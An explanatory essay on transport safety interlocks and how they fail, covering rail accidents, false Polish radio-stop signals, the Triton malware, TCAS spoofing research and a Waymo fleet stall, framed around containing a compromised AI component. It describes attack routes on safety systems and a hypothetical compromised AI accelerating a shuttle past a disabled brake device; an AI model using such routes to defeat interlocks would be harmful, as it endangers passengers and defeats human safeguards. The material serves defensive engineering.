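Researchers are also studying how trains can respond after a failure. A driver usually feels an impact, but a train without a driver needs sensors to detect one. Posner and colleagues showed that detecting impacts with on-board sensors and AI analysis is feasible. *Driving-Over Detection in the Railway Environment* (2026) sets out initial requirements for detecting collisions and objects that a train has run over. Such a system can stop the train and call for help, but only after the harm has begun.

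### Cambrian line, 2017: the missing speed limits

Conventional train protection can also fail to detect danger, without any AI or attacker. On 20 October 2017, a train on the Cambrian Coast line ran at about 80 km/h through a temporary 30 km/h limit, which was meant to give people at a level crossing enough time to see trains coming. Nobody was hurt, but the train's speed cut that time to about three-eighths.

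RAIB traced the failure to an automatic restart of the radio block centre the night before. The restart erased the temporary speed limits from the centre's memory, and another computer should have reloaded them. That computer had a fault, probably because of a corrupted database, and sent nothing. Trains then received movement authorities without the limits, so ETCS did not enforce them.

The designers had foreseen that the reloading might go wrong. They had built the reloading computer to SIL 2, whereas the overall task required SIL 4, so they added a human check. After each restart, signallers compared the limits on a screen with a printed list before letting trains run. But the same software both reloaded the limits and updated the screen. When it failed, the screen kept showing the old limits as active, so the signallers' check could not reveal the fault.

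The reliability target for ETCS did not cover this kind of failure. It allows the main hazard at most twice per billion hours for each train, but defines that hazard as exceeding the safe speed or distance "as advised to ETCS", so a train that obeys a wrong limit doesn't count. The rules do require the data to be of matching quality, but the Cambrian system did not achieve that.

Drivers were a weak backup. They were supposed to know the temporary limits from weekly notices, but the first three to use the line that morning reported no problem, and the fourth reported one only after speeding through the restriction. An ATO system that took its speed limits from ETCS would have had no weekly notice to check them against. Staff restoring the service also failed to save the logs, which the system then overwrote, so RAIB could not confirm the cause. If an attacker had deleted the limits, the evidence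 might have been lost in the same way.

The incident also shows how an AI component could affect safety without driving a train. Train protection would enforce whatever temporary speed limits an AI tool supplied, even though the tool might look like office software. If an attacker made the tool omit a limit, ETCS would not supply the missing one.

### Joo Koon, 2017: the train that seemed too short

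On 15 November 2017, a train in Singapore hit the back of another that had stopped at Joo Koon station. The collision injured 37 people (Khaw, 2018, *Written Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question*). The line used new CBTC signalling on an extension and older equipment on the rest. Khaw blamed a logic fault in the CBTC software, which could not handle a particular combination of failures that arose from running the two systems together.

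CBTC surrounds each train with a protective "bubble" that other trains must stay out of. The Straits Times (2017), drawing on the transport authority's account, reported that the first train had lost its bubble when it passed a trackside device on the older part of the line. The train was safe there because the older system did not use the bubble. Giam points out in *LTA's explanation raises more questions than answers* that the train had two protective bubbles and had lost both long before the collision.

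The second train stopped 36 metres behind the first, then moved forward. Investigators preliminarily found that the system had treated the six-car train ahead as a three-car one, according to Stomp's *Joo Koon train collision*. If the three uncounted cars were at the back and each was about 23 metres long, the system would have overestimated the gap between the trains by roughly 70 metres.

The driver of the second train could not apply the emergency brakes in time. The *Oral Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question* (2018) adds that neither the drivers nor the control centre knew that the bubble could be deactivated. If they had known, the driver could have switched to manual control. Human supervision is a poor backup for automatic protection when the supervisors have not been told how that protection can fail.

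### Tsuen Wan line, 2019: the backup without a crossover

The Hong Kong accident happened at 2.44 a.m. on 18 March 2019, during a drill with no passengers aboard. A train entering Central station at 19 km/h struck another leaving over a crossover at 31 km/h. The driver of the arriving train had pressed the emergency stop, but too late to prevent the collision. The impact damaged three cars of the departing train, and both drivers went to hospital but left the same day.

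The drill tested what would happen if two of the three zone controllers failed. The main controller had a backup that stayed fully synchronised with it. The designers deliberately withheld some of the shared data from the third controller, so that bad data that disabled the first two would not disable it too. This was a sensible precaution against common-cause failure, but it meant the third controller had to rebuild the missing data when it took over.

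Some of that data described places where two trains could collide, including the crossover. EMSD found that a programming error in July 2017 had stopped the third computer from running the routine that rebuilt this data. When that computer took over, its data no longer listed the crossover as a conflict, so automatic train protection let both trains enter it.

The design documents had omitted the need to rebuild this data, and the contractor had not fully simulated conflicting routes under the third computer. An independent safety assessor had warned in February and again in early March 2019 that the software's development process left an unacceptably high chance of an unsafe incident. But the assessor's remit did not cover whether the system was ready for tests with trains, and no party clearly told the operator to stop. EMSD's consultants found no evidence that waiting for the next software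 version would have removed the error.

Thales had supplied the system in Singapore and was part of the joint venture that supplied Hong Kong's. Two days after the Hong Kong collision, Chua (2019) wrote for Singapore's transport authority, in *Causes for Joo Koon station, Hong Kong MTR incidents different*, that the two incidents had completely different causes. The later investigation supports him on the software faults. But in both places, and on the Cambrian line, the protection system treated missing data as permission to proceed. A track circuit normally does the opposite and treats a loss of current as a sign that a train is present.

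Designers can apply the same rule to data. They could program a restarted computer to authorise no movement until it had accounted for every speed limit and every conflict on a separately stored list. The Cambrian system resembled one on a French high-speed line, where the designers instead kept temporary limits in memory that survives a restart. Either measure would also make it harder for an attacker to remove a limit unnoticed, provided the attacker could not alter the stored copy.

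### Łódź, 2008: points that moved under trams

The tram derailments in Łódź resulted from an attack on the track switches. One driver tried to turn right, but his tram went left, and its rear wagon derailed and hit a passing tram, according to iTnews' *Teenager hacks Polish tram system*. A 14-year-old told police that he had switched the tracks three times and caused one of the four derailments, according to Dark Reading's *Teenage Hacker Takes Over Polish Tram System* (2008).

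In *Hacking Polish Trams*, Schneier (2008) concluded that obscure technology and physical barriers had not been enough to protect the controls. This weak protection explains how the boy could send a command, but not why the points moved while a tram was on them. Readers of Schneier's blog, one of whom lived in Łódź, wrote that pressure sensors should have stopped the points from moving, and suggested that the boy had found a faulty set. Nobody appears to have confirmed this officially.

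The lock could not detect the tram if the sensors had failed, and it did not cover this danger if those points had no sensors. A working railway interlocking would have rejected the command because the track was occupied, without needing to identify the sender.

Better passwords or encryption might have kept the boy out. They would do much less against a compromised AI dispatching tool, because it would already have permission to request movements. The points would still need a lock that detects the tram independently of that tool.

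## Safe states, and what happens when stopping is not safe

A lock on a set of points, a train's emergency brake and a conflict monitor all deal with danger by stopping traffic or slowing it sharply. The fourth premise of the containment argument depends on this, because it requires the equipment to reach a safe state before harm occurs. A train can usually reach one by stopping at a red signal, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop, and a road vehicle that stops safely may still endanger the people stuck behind it.

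### Safe from what, and for how long

A safe state is a condition that a system can enter and hold without causing harm. To judge whether a particular state qualifies, an engineer has to specify which harm it prevents and for how long. The time premise then becomes two conditions:

$$t_{\text{stop}} < t_{\text{harm}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad t_{\text{hold}} > t_{\text{restore}}$$

Here *t*<sub>stop</sub> is the time needed to reach the state, and *t*<sub>harm</sub> is the time until the harm would occur. *t*<sub>hold</sub> is how long people can remain in the state without coming to harm, and *t*<sub>restore</sub> is how long staff need to get them moving again or get them out. For a train, the first condition depends mostly on braking distance. An attacker can make the second fail without tampering with the interlock, by slowing recovery.

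| Case | What stopping prevents | What it leaves or makes worse | How long it stays safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train in a smoke-filled tunnel | A collision with another train | Passengers breathe smoke | Minutes at most |
| Aircraft in flight | It can't stop, but circling can keep it clear of others | It burns fuel | Until its reserves run low |
| Driverless car on a motorway | The car driving into something | Other vehicles may hit it | Seconds in a traffic lane, longer on the hard shoulder |
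| City whose signals all flash | Conflicting greens | Queues that also trap ambulances | Minutes at rush hour, all night on empty roads |

Japanese train crews used to have orders to stop immediately if their train caught fire. In November 1972 a crew did so inside the Hokuriku tunnel, and 30 people died. Railways now generally want a burning train to keep going until it reaches the open air, if it can. Many trains that use long tunnels let the driver override a passenger's emergency brake until the train is out of the tunnel.

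Similarly, a driverless car trying to reach the hard shoulder needs working steering, sensors and software for perhaps half a minute after the fault.

Flashing signals become less safe as queues grow. If drivers taking turns get one car through a junction every three seconds, 1,200 cars pass in an hour. If 1,800 arrive in that time, the queue grows by 600 cars an hour and soon blocks the next junction.

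### False stop signals in Poland

Fail-safe equipment stops when something seems wrong, so an attacker who only wants disruption doesn't have to defeat it. A false alarm is enough.

Polish railways use an emergency radio signal called radio-stop to make trains brake. Overnight on 25–26 August 2023, unauthorised signals delayed more than 20 services in the north-west, according to Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023). More signals followed over the weekend, and railway staff reported hearing the Russian anthem on their radios. PAP's *No indication of Russian role in train interference says security official* puts the total at nearly 100 trains halted or delayed. Another 25 trains stopped the following Tuesday, according to Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions* (2023). Prosecutors charged two men,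 one of them a police officer, over some of the stops. A senior security official said there was no evidence of Russian involvement.

The system had no way to check who sent the signals, so the sender did not have to break into anything. The Polish security website Niebezpiecznik therefore refused to call the incidents cyberattacks. The incidents still delayed passengers, and a better firewall would not have prevented the delays.

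The network operator said the August signals had affected only the timetable. *Mężczyzna, który zatrzymywał pociągi systemem radio-stop, ujęty na gorącym uczynku*, from Poland's Internal Security Agency (ABW), describes a later case in which a 57-year-old man had been stopping trains on bridges in Wrocław for more than a year. The agency said this risked a major disaster. The two assessments are compatible because a train standing on open track has signals to protect it from the train behind, but passengers on a bridge may have no safe way out.

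Staff can limit the disruption by checking alarms quickly. Ireneusz Merchel, then head of the network operator, said in Radio Kraków's *Wymiana urządzeń Radio Stop zajmie Polskim Liniom Kolejowym jeszcze rok* that dispatchers and drivers contacted each other immediately after a signal, and that trains moved again within minutes if the alarm was false. Strangers had broadcast over the staff radios and could interfere with this check, so a telephone would be safer.

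The lasting remedy is GSM-R, a digital radio system for railways. Poland's infrastructure ministry told parliament that the operator could not completely switch off the old signal until GSM-R was running (Ministerstwo Infrastruktury, 2025). The ministry could not give a completion date. The national project is meant to equip about 13,800 km of line. The system was due to cover about 1,500 km by early 2026, according to PKP Polskie Linie Kolejowe's *Nowe odcinki z cyfrową łącznością kolejową. GSM‑R obejmuje kolejne linie w Polsce* (2026).

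### The end-of-train brake weakness

American freight trains have a similar weakness. A device on the last wagon reports to the locomotive by radio and can apply the brakes at the rear when the driver signals it to. The US government agency CISA warned in *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol* (July 2025) that an attacker could send the device false brake commands, which could stop a train suddenly or cause its brakes to fail. CISA knew of no attack that had used the weakness.

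Train protection offers little defence against a false brake command, because it works by applying the brakes when a train exceeds a limit. If the command could also cause brake failure, as CISA warns, a function designed to bring the train to a safe state could leave it without working brakes.

Neil Smith, one of the two researchers whom CISA credits, found the problem in 2012 and told the industry about it. He later learned that someone had reported it in 2005. SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio* quotes his view that a distant attacker could cause derailments or shut down the national railway. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, replied that an attacker would need access to rail lines, specialised equipment and deep knowledge of the protocol. He considered widespread attacks unlikely unless the attackers had a large presence across the country. Butera's argument is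 convincing for a national shutdown, but much less so for a single train, which one person might be able to stop.

Replacing the equipment will take years. Siemens has no software fix planned for its existing devices, since the flaw is in the protocol they all share. The Association of American Railroads chose a new radio standard in April 2025, according to *Association of American Railroads Selects dot16 Protocol* (2025), a statement from Ondas, which led the standard's development. About 70,000 devices need upgrading. SecurityWeek expected the work to start in 2026, while FDD's *U.S. Rail Systems at Risk After Industry Ignored Decades-Old Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2025) gives 2027. The railroads' own statement, quoted in Luczak's *CISA Issues EoT, HoT Device Advisory*, gave no date. Smith estimates that full replacement could cost over $7 billion and take more than five years, so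 a 2027 start could leave some old devices in use until at least 2032.

### How one radio fault stopped Germany's trains

GSM-R should make false alarms harder to send in Poland, but it also adds a risk, because its failure can stop every train on a railway that relies on it throughout. Late on 23 June 2026, GSM-R failed across Germany and all the trains on the national network stopped. The network has 33,400 km of line and carries an average of 50,000 trains a day (Moulson, 2026, *German railway says outage that halted all trains was caused by scheduled*). The operator said a scheduled component replacement had triggered the fault. No evidence of a cyberattack emerged, according to SC Media's *Nationwide GSM-R outage halts German trains* (2026).

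Drivers and control centres use GSM-R for safety-related communication, so trains could not run safely without it even where the track and signals were sound. Freight trains also stopped, but Hamburg's metro was unaffected, according to RailMarket's *Radio failure stops trains across Germany*. Deutsche Bahn's chief executive said staff had stabilised the situation with an emergency system, and service resumed after about two hours. Some passengers were still travelling the next morning.

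An attacker who disabled the same radio system might cause the same stop without touching any interlocking. The stop would protect passengers from collisions, but a regional transport minister had good reason to ask for emergency mechanisms to keep some trains moving. A separate, simpler radio could let trains proceed slowly to the next station, provided it didn't share the component that failed.

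### What aviation does instead of stopping

Aviation has to keep aircraft apart while they are moving, and has several ways to do so when equipment fails. If controllers lose radar, they can separate aircraft by procedure, using the times, heights and positions that pilots report by radio. Procedural separation takes far more space. With radar, controllers typically keep aircraft at the same height at least 5 nautical miles apart on long-distance routes. A procedural gap might be ten minutes, or 80 nautical miles at 480 knots, so a single route at one height could carry only a sixteenth as many aircraft.

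Procedure therefore works only if traffic is light, and authorities can reduce traffic in advance. In November 2025 the FAA announced it would cut flights at 40 airports, by 4% at first and by 10% within a week, because safety reports showed growing stress on the system.

A ground stop is more drastic, but it gives controllers fewer aircraft to manage with whatever equipment still works. The longest US stop since September 2001 lasted from about 3:30 p.m. to 8:15 p.m. Eastern time on 13 November 2026. According to Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026), a flood of data had disrupted radar feeds and radio communications at 17 of the 22 en route centres. The flood of about 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds was enough to destabilise the old equipment.

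The FAA found no indication of a cyberattack. It traced the excess data to a radar site in Texas and a radio site in Arkansas, where its network contractor, L3Harris, had been installing a new router. The network stabilised when L3Harris blocked both sites. On 1 December the head of the FAA told Congress that the cause was installing a new router on a flawed fibre-optic line (Associated Press, *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*, 2026). L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a switch from copper wire to fibre. The router's maker said the device had worked as the installer configured it (Hanson, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, 2026). The FAA and the two companies disagree about who was at fault, but all three describe a technical failure.

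About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the stop began, and all of them landed safely. They could not have waited for the network to recover, because the stop lasted four and three-quarter hours. US rules require airliners on domestic flights to carry only 45 minutes of fuel beyond what they need to reach their destination and an alternate airport. Controllers guided them down using the radio frequencies and radar feeds that still worked. The outage is reassuring about a partial failure, but it doesn't show what would happen if an attacker disabled radar and radio completely.

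The last layer of protection is the collision-avoidance equipment on board airliners. It exchanges signals directly with other aircraft, so it works without the ground network, and it instructs pilots to climb or descend if a collision is imminent. It is a backup for occasional mistakes and is unsuitable for managing crowded airspace. It can also give false alerts, and it doesn't give climb or descend instructions close to the ground, where the Washington collision of January 2025 occurred.

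### When a driverless fleet stops together

Driverless cars can usually stop more safely than aircraft, but hundreds of them may stop for the same reason at the same time. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. Traffic signals went dark, and Waymo robotaxis stopped in the streets. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the outage also knocked out mobile networks, which the cars use to reach remote staff.

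Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and they got through more than 7,000 that day. But a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm its choice. According to Waymo, quoted by Stanford CIS, so many requests came in at once that a backlog formed and replies were late.

A backlog of cars waiting for help can grow quickly. Suppose 20 workers can each answer two requests a minute, or 40 in all. At 10 requests a minute, they have time to spare. If requests jump to 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to answer. The waiting cars also block others, which may then need help too.

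Accounts of the scale differ. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from the county transport authority (SFCTA), reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. "Stoppages" is probably the better description because one car can stop several times. Waymo said in a filing that not all of these stoppages were related to dark signals and that some cars later continued by themselves.

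The effects on emergency services are clearer. SFCTA reports that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency crews, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. At 5:46 p.m., the mayor was texting Waymo's chief executive about a blocked fire engine, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

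Each car's decision to wait may have been defensible, but together the waiting cars kept help from reaching people. Stanford CIS argues that some cars may have to move before others can, which is hard to arrange if the operator treats each car as independent. California's regulator has taken up part of this problem. Its staff asked Waymo for more information about rider safety during disruptions, and the company supplied it in May (CPUC, 2026).

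Nobody attacked the fleet, but an attacker might be able to cause a similar halt, even with the traffic lights working, by altering a model that every car uses or cutting the link to the remote staff. The interlock in each car would not protect against this, because it is designed to stop the car.

### Fail-operational design and manual working

Where stopping is dangerous, engineers use fail-operational design, which keeps the equipment working after a fault. If a vehicle has two steering computers, a disagreement between them reveals a fault but may not show which computer is wrong. With three, the vehicle can follow the majority. As with duplicated interlocks, the extra computers don't protect against an attacker who finds a flaw in software they all run, so at least one needs different software and a different way of receiving updates.

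In a degraded mode, the equipment provides a reduced service that its remaining parts can support. A driverless car might drive slowly to the next exit, and a train might run slowly enough for the driver to stop within the distance they can see. Traffic signals at a junction can fall back on a stored timing plan, which moves far more traffic than flashing lights do.

Manual operation is the fallback that depends least on software, but it needs many people. When the FAA's flight-plan system failed in both Atlanta and Salt Lake City in November 2009, staff entered the data by hand and flights ran up to 90 minutes late, according to AIN's *ATC System Failure Causes Delays* (2009). They could do this because they knew what to enter and the failure was short.

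A long failure is much harder to cover. In 2023 the Polish city of Olsztyn lost its traffic control system for several weeks, according to Industrial Cyber's *Cyber hackers target Polish rail network, cause operational disruptions*. A city that needed two police officers at each of 40 busy junctions, in three shifts a day, would have to fill 240 shifts daily, or 5,040 over three weeks. Few police forces could spare that many officers, so a city is better off with a stored plan in every cabinet and officers at only the worst junctions.

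Staff who rely on an AI also need practice working without it. An operator could switch the tool off for one quiet shift a month and measure the resulting delay. Such exercises test the equipment too, as the 2019 drill in Hong Kong did.

### Is disruption an acceptable price?

Engineers often defend fail-safe design by arguing that a late train is better than a crash. For one train the arithmetic supports them. Let *D* be the harm done by a needless stop, *H* the harm of a collision and *q* the share of stop signals that are genuine. If every genuine signal prevents a collision, a driver should obey whenever

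$$q > \frac{D}{H}$$

If a collision is 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop, drivers should obey a stop signal as long as more than one in 10,000 is genuine. Even a determined hoaxer would struggle to send enough false signals to change that. Polish train drivers were therefore right to stop for the false signals in August 2023, and the railway's task is to make such signals harder to send and quicker to cancel.

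The calculation assumes a fixed harm per stop, *D*, but that harm can rise with the number of vehicles that stop together. A single stalled car delays the people behind it, while hundreds can trap an ambulance. A long rail shutdown may send passengers onto the roads, where travel is more dangerous. An attacker who can trigger the stop can also choose the worst time for it. The disruption is acceptable when a stop is local and short, but the case for stopping is much weaker when it affects a whole city or a whole fleet.

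This complicates the case for latched interlocks, which keep a vehicle stopped until a person has investigated. If all 1,000 cars in a fleet stopped at once, and 20 workers each needed ten minutes per car, the last car would wait more than eight hours. A fleet operator could reduce that risk by sending new models to a few cars at a time, so that one bad update can't stop them all, and by giving every car a simple backup that can still pull over to the kerb.

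## Attacks on the interlock itself

A simple backup that can pull a car over to the kerb helps only if the attacker can't alter the backup too. This is the tamper resistance premise of the containment argument. Many interlocks contain a computer, take their settings from a laptop or get their measurements by radio, so the defence people often give for the premise, that nobody can hack a hard-wired device, is true of only some interlocks.

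### "A hard-wired device cannot be hacked"

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. The interlock is hard-wired, so no message can change how it works.
2. An attacker cannot change its settings.
3. Its inputs are true.
4. Nobody has bypassed it.
5. Therefore, a remote attacker cannot get a dangerous command past it.

Unlike the door switch on a microwave oven, a traffic signal's conflict monitor is usually not fully hard-wired. Technicians in Michigan had fixed the table of permitted movements with physical wires, but a processor still had to read the table and act on it. An engineer can often find out whether a device is fully hard-wired by asking how the manufacturer corrects software errors, because if the device accepts updates, somebody can change how it works.

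An attacker could also tamper with an interlock's settings before they are loaded. California's conflict monitors read their settings from a removable memory key, which keeps the settings off the network. But if an engineer prepares the key on an infected computer, the malware could change the settings to allow two conflicting green signals at once.

Some inputs are easier for an outsider to falsify than others. Changing the voltage on a lamp wire generally takes access to the cabinet, whereas anyone with a suitable transmitter can send a radio signal.

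Technicians sometimes have to bypass an interlock to test or repair the equipment around it. Suppose they do this four times a year, for two hours each time, and forget to remove one bypass in 100. An annual inspection finds the forgotten ones after six months on average. The planned bypasses leave the equipment unprotected for 8 hours a year, and the forgotten ones add an average of 4 × 0.01 × 4,380, or about 175 hours. The interlock is then off about 2% of the time, so even a device built to SIL 3 would protect no better than SIL 1. If an alarm exposed each forgotten bypass within a day, the total would fall to about 9 hours, or 0.1%. These averages apply only if hazards occur at random, but an attacker who can read the maintenance schedule can wait for a bypass.

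### Triton, 2017

The best-known attack on a safety system took place at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The plant's Triconex safety controllers, made by Schneider Electric, were designed to shut it down in an emergency. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the attackers got into the office network, then the plant's operational network, and then the safety system. They used the Triton malware in June 2017 and again in August. The US government attributes the malware to a Russian state research institute.

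The attackers could reach the controllers because the safety network had a path to the rest of the plant. CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), which uses another name for the same malware, explains that the attackers first had to compromise a computer on the safety network. The controllers did not require a password or other proof of identity from a computer sending them a program. Engineers could restrict which computers could connect to the controllers, but only by network address, so an attacker who had taken over the programming workstation could still connect.

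Each controller also had a physical key switch. Cisco notes that the controllers accept new programs only when the key is turned to PROGRAM, so it must have been in that position when the attackers loaded Triton. If staff had turned the key to RUN and removed it, this attack would have failed at that step. Turning it back after the infection would not have helped. CISA found that an infected controller acted on the attackers' messages whatever the key's position, apparently because the switch setting was enforced by the controller's software, which Triton had changed.

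Bugs in the Triton malware caused an anomaly that several controllers detected, and the plant automatically shut down into a safe state. Investigators then found the malware while examining the shutdown. The fail-safe design worked, but that is weak evidence that the controllers were secure, because better-written malware might not have triggered a shutdown. The attackers later broke into a file server to learn how the plant had responded.

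Triton would not have caused an accident by itself. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security relayed the US analysts' explanation that a safety system doesn't run the process, so degrading it won't disrupt a process that is running normally. People get hurt if the process becomes dangerous while the safety system isn't working. CISA thought it very likely that someone had developed a second component to disrupt the process, but nobody had revealed one when it published its analysis.

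### What carries over to transport

In a transport system, a compromised AI could be that second component. An attacker might disable the airport shuttle's brake device weeks in advance, and the shuttle would run normally until the AI accelerated towards the barrier. Regular testing would give the attacker less time to exploit the disabled device, provided the test applied the brakes and didn't rely only on the device's own status report.

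Railways have a more serious problem than the plant did, because a railway interlocking itself moves the points and clears the signals. An attacker who controlled it could endanger trains without compromising anything else. A conflict monitor is closer to the plant's safety system, because it acts on the traffic lights only when something goes wrong.

The malware can't be reused unchanged on other controllers because the attackers wrote it for one model and a narrow range of software versions. CISA concluded that even newer Triconex models would need a different version. Building it took a long time and detailed knowledge of the equipment, which puts this kind of attack beyond most criminals, although AI tools may be making such attacks easier. CISA also warned that others could learn from public samples of the malware. Schneider fixed the flaw in June 2018, but the FBI reported almost four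 years later that older versions were still in use. Railways keep equipment for decades, so they should expect the same delay in replacing vulnerable versions.

### False aircraft in the cockpit

An attacker can defeat an airliner's collision-avoidance equipment, called TCAS, without altering it at all. TCAS queries nearby aircraft by radio, and each replies after a fixed delay of 128 microseconds. It works out the distance *R* from the total time Δ*T* between query and reply:

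$$R = \frac{c}{2}\,(\Delta T - 128\ \mu\text{s})$$

where *c* is the speed of light. A reply after 148 microseconds, for example, puts the other aircraft 3 km away. TCAS takes the other aircraft's altitude from the reply itself. Pilots must obey its orders to climb or descend even if a controller has told them something else.

Earlier attempts to fake an aircraft had failed because of the precise timing required. Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues (2024), in *On a Collision Course*, reported the first attacks that worked on real equipment. They tested certified TCAS units inside a shielded enclosure and assumed an attacker with about $10,000 of commercially available hardware. They could make a false aircraft appear at any altitude they chose and, if the transmitter was within about 4.2 km of the target, at any distance down to zero. In 200 trials with a false aircraft placed very close, TCAS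 issued an instruction to climb or descend within about 20 seconds.

The researchers also found that TCAS has a remote bypass. Ground stations can instruct it to stop issuing climb and descend orders, to prevent needless ones when aircraft approach parallel runways. TCAS doesn't check who sent the instruction, and the researchers' forged instructions worked every time. Each instruction lapses after four minutes, but an attacker could renew it.

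In the containment argument, the bypass is a failure of tamper resistance, because an outsider changes a setting. The false aircraft is a failure of recognition, since TCAS works as designed but responds to an aircraft that isn't there.

A false order to climb is more dangerous than a false order to stop a train, because it can send an aircraft towards real traffic. *On the Feasibility of Exploiting Traffic Collision Avoidance System Vulnerabilities*, a 2020 paper, found that under some conditions an aircraft under attack could face a higher risk of collision with TCAS than without it. This is a reason to secure TCAS rather than remove it, since it prevents collisions and no deliberate attack on it has been confirmed.

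An attack outside the laboratory would be harder because the attacker would need a powerful enough transmitter and would have to pick out one aircraft's signals from many and know where that aircraft was. The 4.2 km range is also too short to reach an airliner at cruising altitude from the ground, so aircraft are mainly exposed near airports.

In January 2025 the US government responded with CISA's advisory *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*. CISA judged both flaws unlikely to be exploited outside a laboratory and knew of no case where either had been. Airlines can prevent the remote bypass by fitting a newer transponder or by replacing TCAS with its successor, ACAS X, but CISA had no mitigation for the false aircraft.

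Any remedy from ACAS X is a long way off. European rules now allow one version of it but don't require it, according to FlightGlobal. In the US, no manufacturer had applied for certification under the first standard, according to an undated FAA presentation, and a bill in Congress would require the agency to plan its deployment. ACAS X also wouldn't stop attacks that use false aircraft. Longo and colleagues cite simulations of ACAS X in which between 44% and 79% of these attacks succeeded, moving the targeted aircraft an average of 590 feet off its path.

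### The false alerts near Washington

Less than six weeks after the advisory, on 1 March 2025, pilots approaching Reagan National Airport received TCAS alerts over a three-hour period to avoid an aircraft that nobody could see. One crew received an instruction to descend when it was only about 1,200 feet up. Three flights broke off their landings, but the crews followed their procedures and all the aircraft stayed safely apart, according to OPSGROUP, an association of flight operations staff.

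Longo, Ratto and colleagues (2026), in *Unknown Target*, reconstructed the event from radio recordings and 110 alert messages broadcast by eight aircraft. Nearly all the messages placed the intruder at the same altitude, but neither pilots nor controllers' radar detected it. The reported distances didn't fit a stationary object, and a real aircraft that close should have been visible. The researchers concluded that a transmitter on the ground had probably faked its distance. They then built one in the laboratory that could appear 1.9 km closer than it was.

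They consider the evidence consistent with a deliberate attack, but the alerts may not have been malicious. In a letter of 14 April 2025, two senior Democrats in the U.S. House of Representatives wrote that the FAA had traced them to a counter-drone system that the Secret Service had operated outside agreed limits. Senator Ted Cruz blamed the Navy as well, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Republicans Raise Concerns Over Aviation Safety Breakdowns*. The Secret Service denied involvement, according to FLYING Magazine's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*.

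Both accounts involve a transmitter on the ground and differ mainly over intent. The FAA's finding makes an official system the more likely source, and in July 2026 Biometric Update reported that federal auditors knew of no successful cyberattack on aircraft electronics. But false orders had reached airliners in flight, so CISA's assurance about the laboratory is now less reassuring. An attacker would still need skill and equipment, but the conditions for fooling TCAS evidently occur near a busy airport.

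### What it costs to protect an interlock

After Triton, the FBI recommended isolated safety networks, one-way gateways, regular audits of the physical keys and an alarm whenever a key is in the PROGRAM position. The table lists these and other protections with their drawbacks.

| Protection | How it works | Main cost | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical write protection | A switch cuts the circuit needed to change the device's memory | A site visit for every change, including urgent security fixes | Malware on the visiting technician's laptop |
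| One-way link | Readings can leave the safety system, but nothing can enter | No remote repairs | Malware on a USB drive that staff carry in |
| Separate suppliers | The interlock and the main controller come from different makers | Two sets of spares, training and contracts | A flaw in a part that both makers buy |
| Authenticated inputs | The interlock rejects messages without a valid cryptographic code | Issuing and renewing keys, and replacing old equipment | False data from a sender with a valid code |
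| Logged bypasses | Each bypass has a named owner, a time limit and an alarm | Slower repairs and more alarms to answer | An attack during an authorised bypass |

Write protection is probably most worthwhile where settings rarely change. If a technician had to spend two hours at each of a city's 400 cabinets, one update would take 800 hours, or 20 working weeks. That is tolerable once every few years but not every month. The switch should physically prevent writing, because software that reads the switch's position can be altered, as it was in the Triton attack.

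A one-way link suits a device that only needs to send reports, such as a conflict monitor. But a railway interlocking has to receive route requests, so its designers can't block all incoming messages. They can restrict those messages to a fixed list of requests and put the programming port on a separate circuit that staff connect only for maintenance.

Buying from separate suppliers makes common-cause failures less likely, but it can also create faults where the two systems meet, as at Joo Koon.

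Authentication would have made Triton harder to install, but perhaps not by much. Later Triconex controllers check a digital signature on each program, but CISA regards this as a stop-gap at best because the signing certificate is stored on the programming workstation. An attacker who controls the workstation can therefore use it to sign malware.

Authentication is hard to add in aviation because new equipment must work with older aircraft. New TCAS collision-avoidance units that ignored replies without a valid code would not detect any older aircraft, but units that accepted such replies would let an attacker pose as one. Longo and colleagues therefore prefer checks that each aircraft can make by itself. An aircraft could compare the angle at which a signal arrives with the altitude the sender reports, which would expose a transmitter on the ground posing as an aircraft overhead. It could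 also compare the signal's frequency shift with the apparent closing speed. These checks need new equipment and new certification, and a check that wrongly rejected a real aircraft could allow a collision.

Finding the transmitter quickly would at least shorten an attack. Longo and colleagues propose locating it from the alert messages that aircraft already broadcast, and in simulation their method had a median error of 855 metres. The method needs no new receivers, which matters because the FAA lacks tools to detect some false signals as they occur, and its officials told federal auditors that budget constraints were a key reason (GAO, *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*).

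### Removing the worst outcome

These protections make an interlock harder to attack. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, developed a method that assumes a capable attacker will eventually get in anyway. Its engineers had good reason to distrust digital protection because, in a 2007 test, they had wrecked a large diesel generator by reprogramming the relay meant to protect it.

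The laboratory calls the method consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering. Applied to the airport shuttle, its four stages might go like this:

1. Choose the outcomes the operator can't accept. Here, the shuttle hits the barrier at full speed with passengers aboard.
2. Map everything that outcome depends on, including the brakes, the distance sensor, the maintenance laptop and the suppliers.
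3. Plan the attack as an intruder would. The likeliest route may be to disable the brake device through the laptop and then use the AI to accelerate.
4. Change the design so that the plan fails, preferably by physical means.

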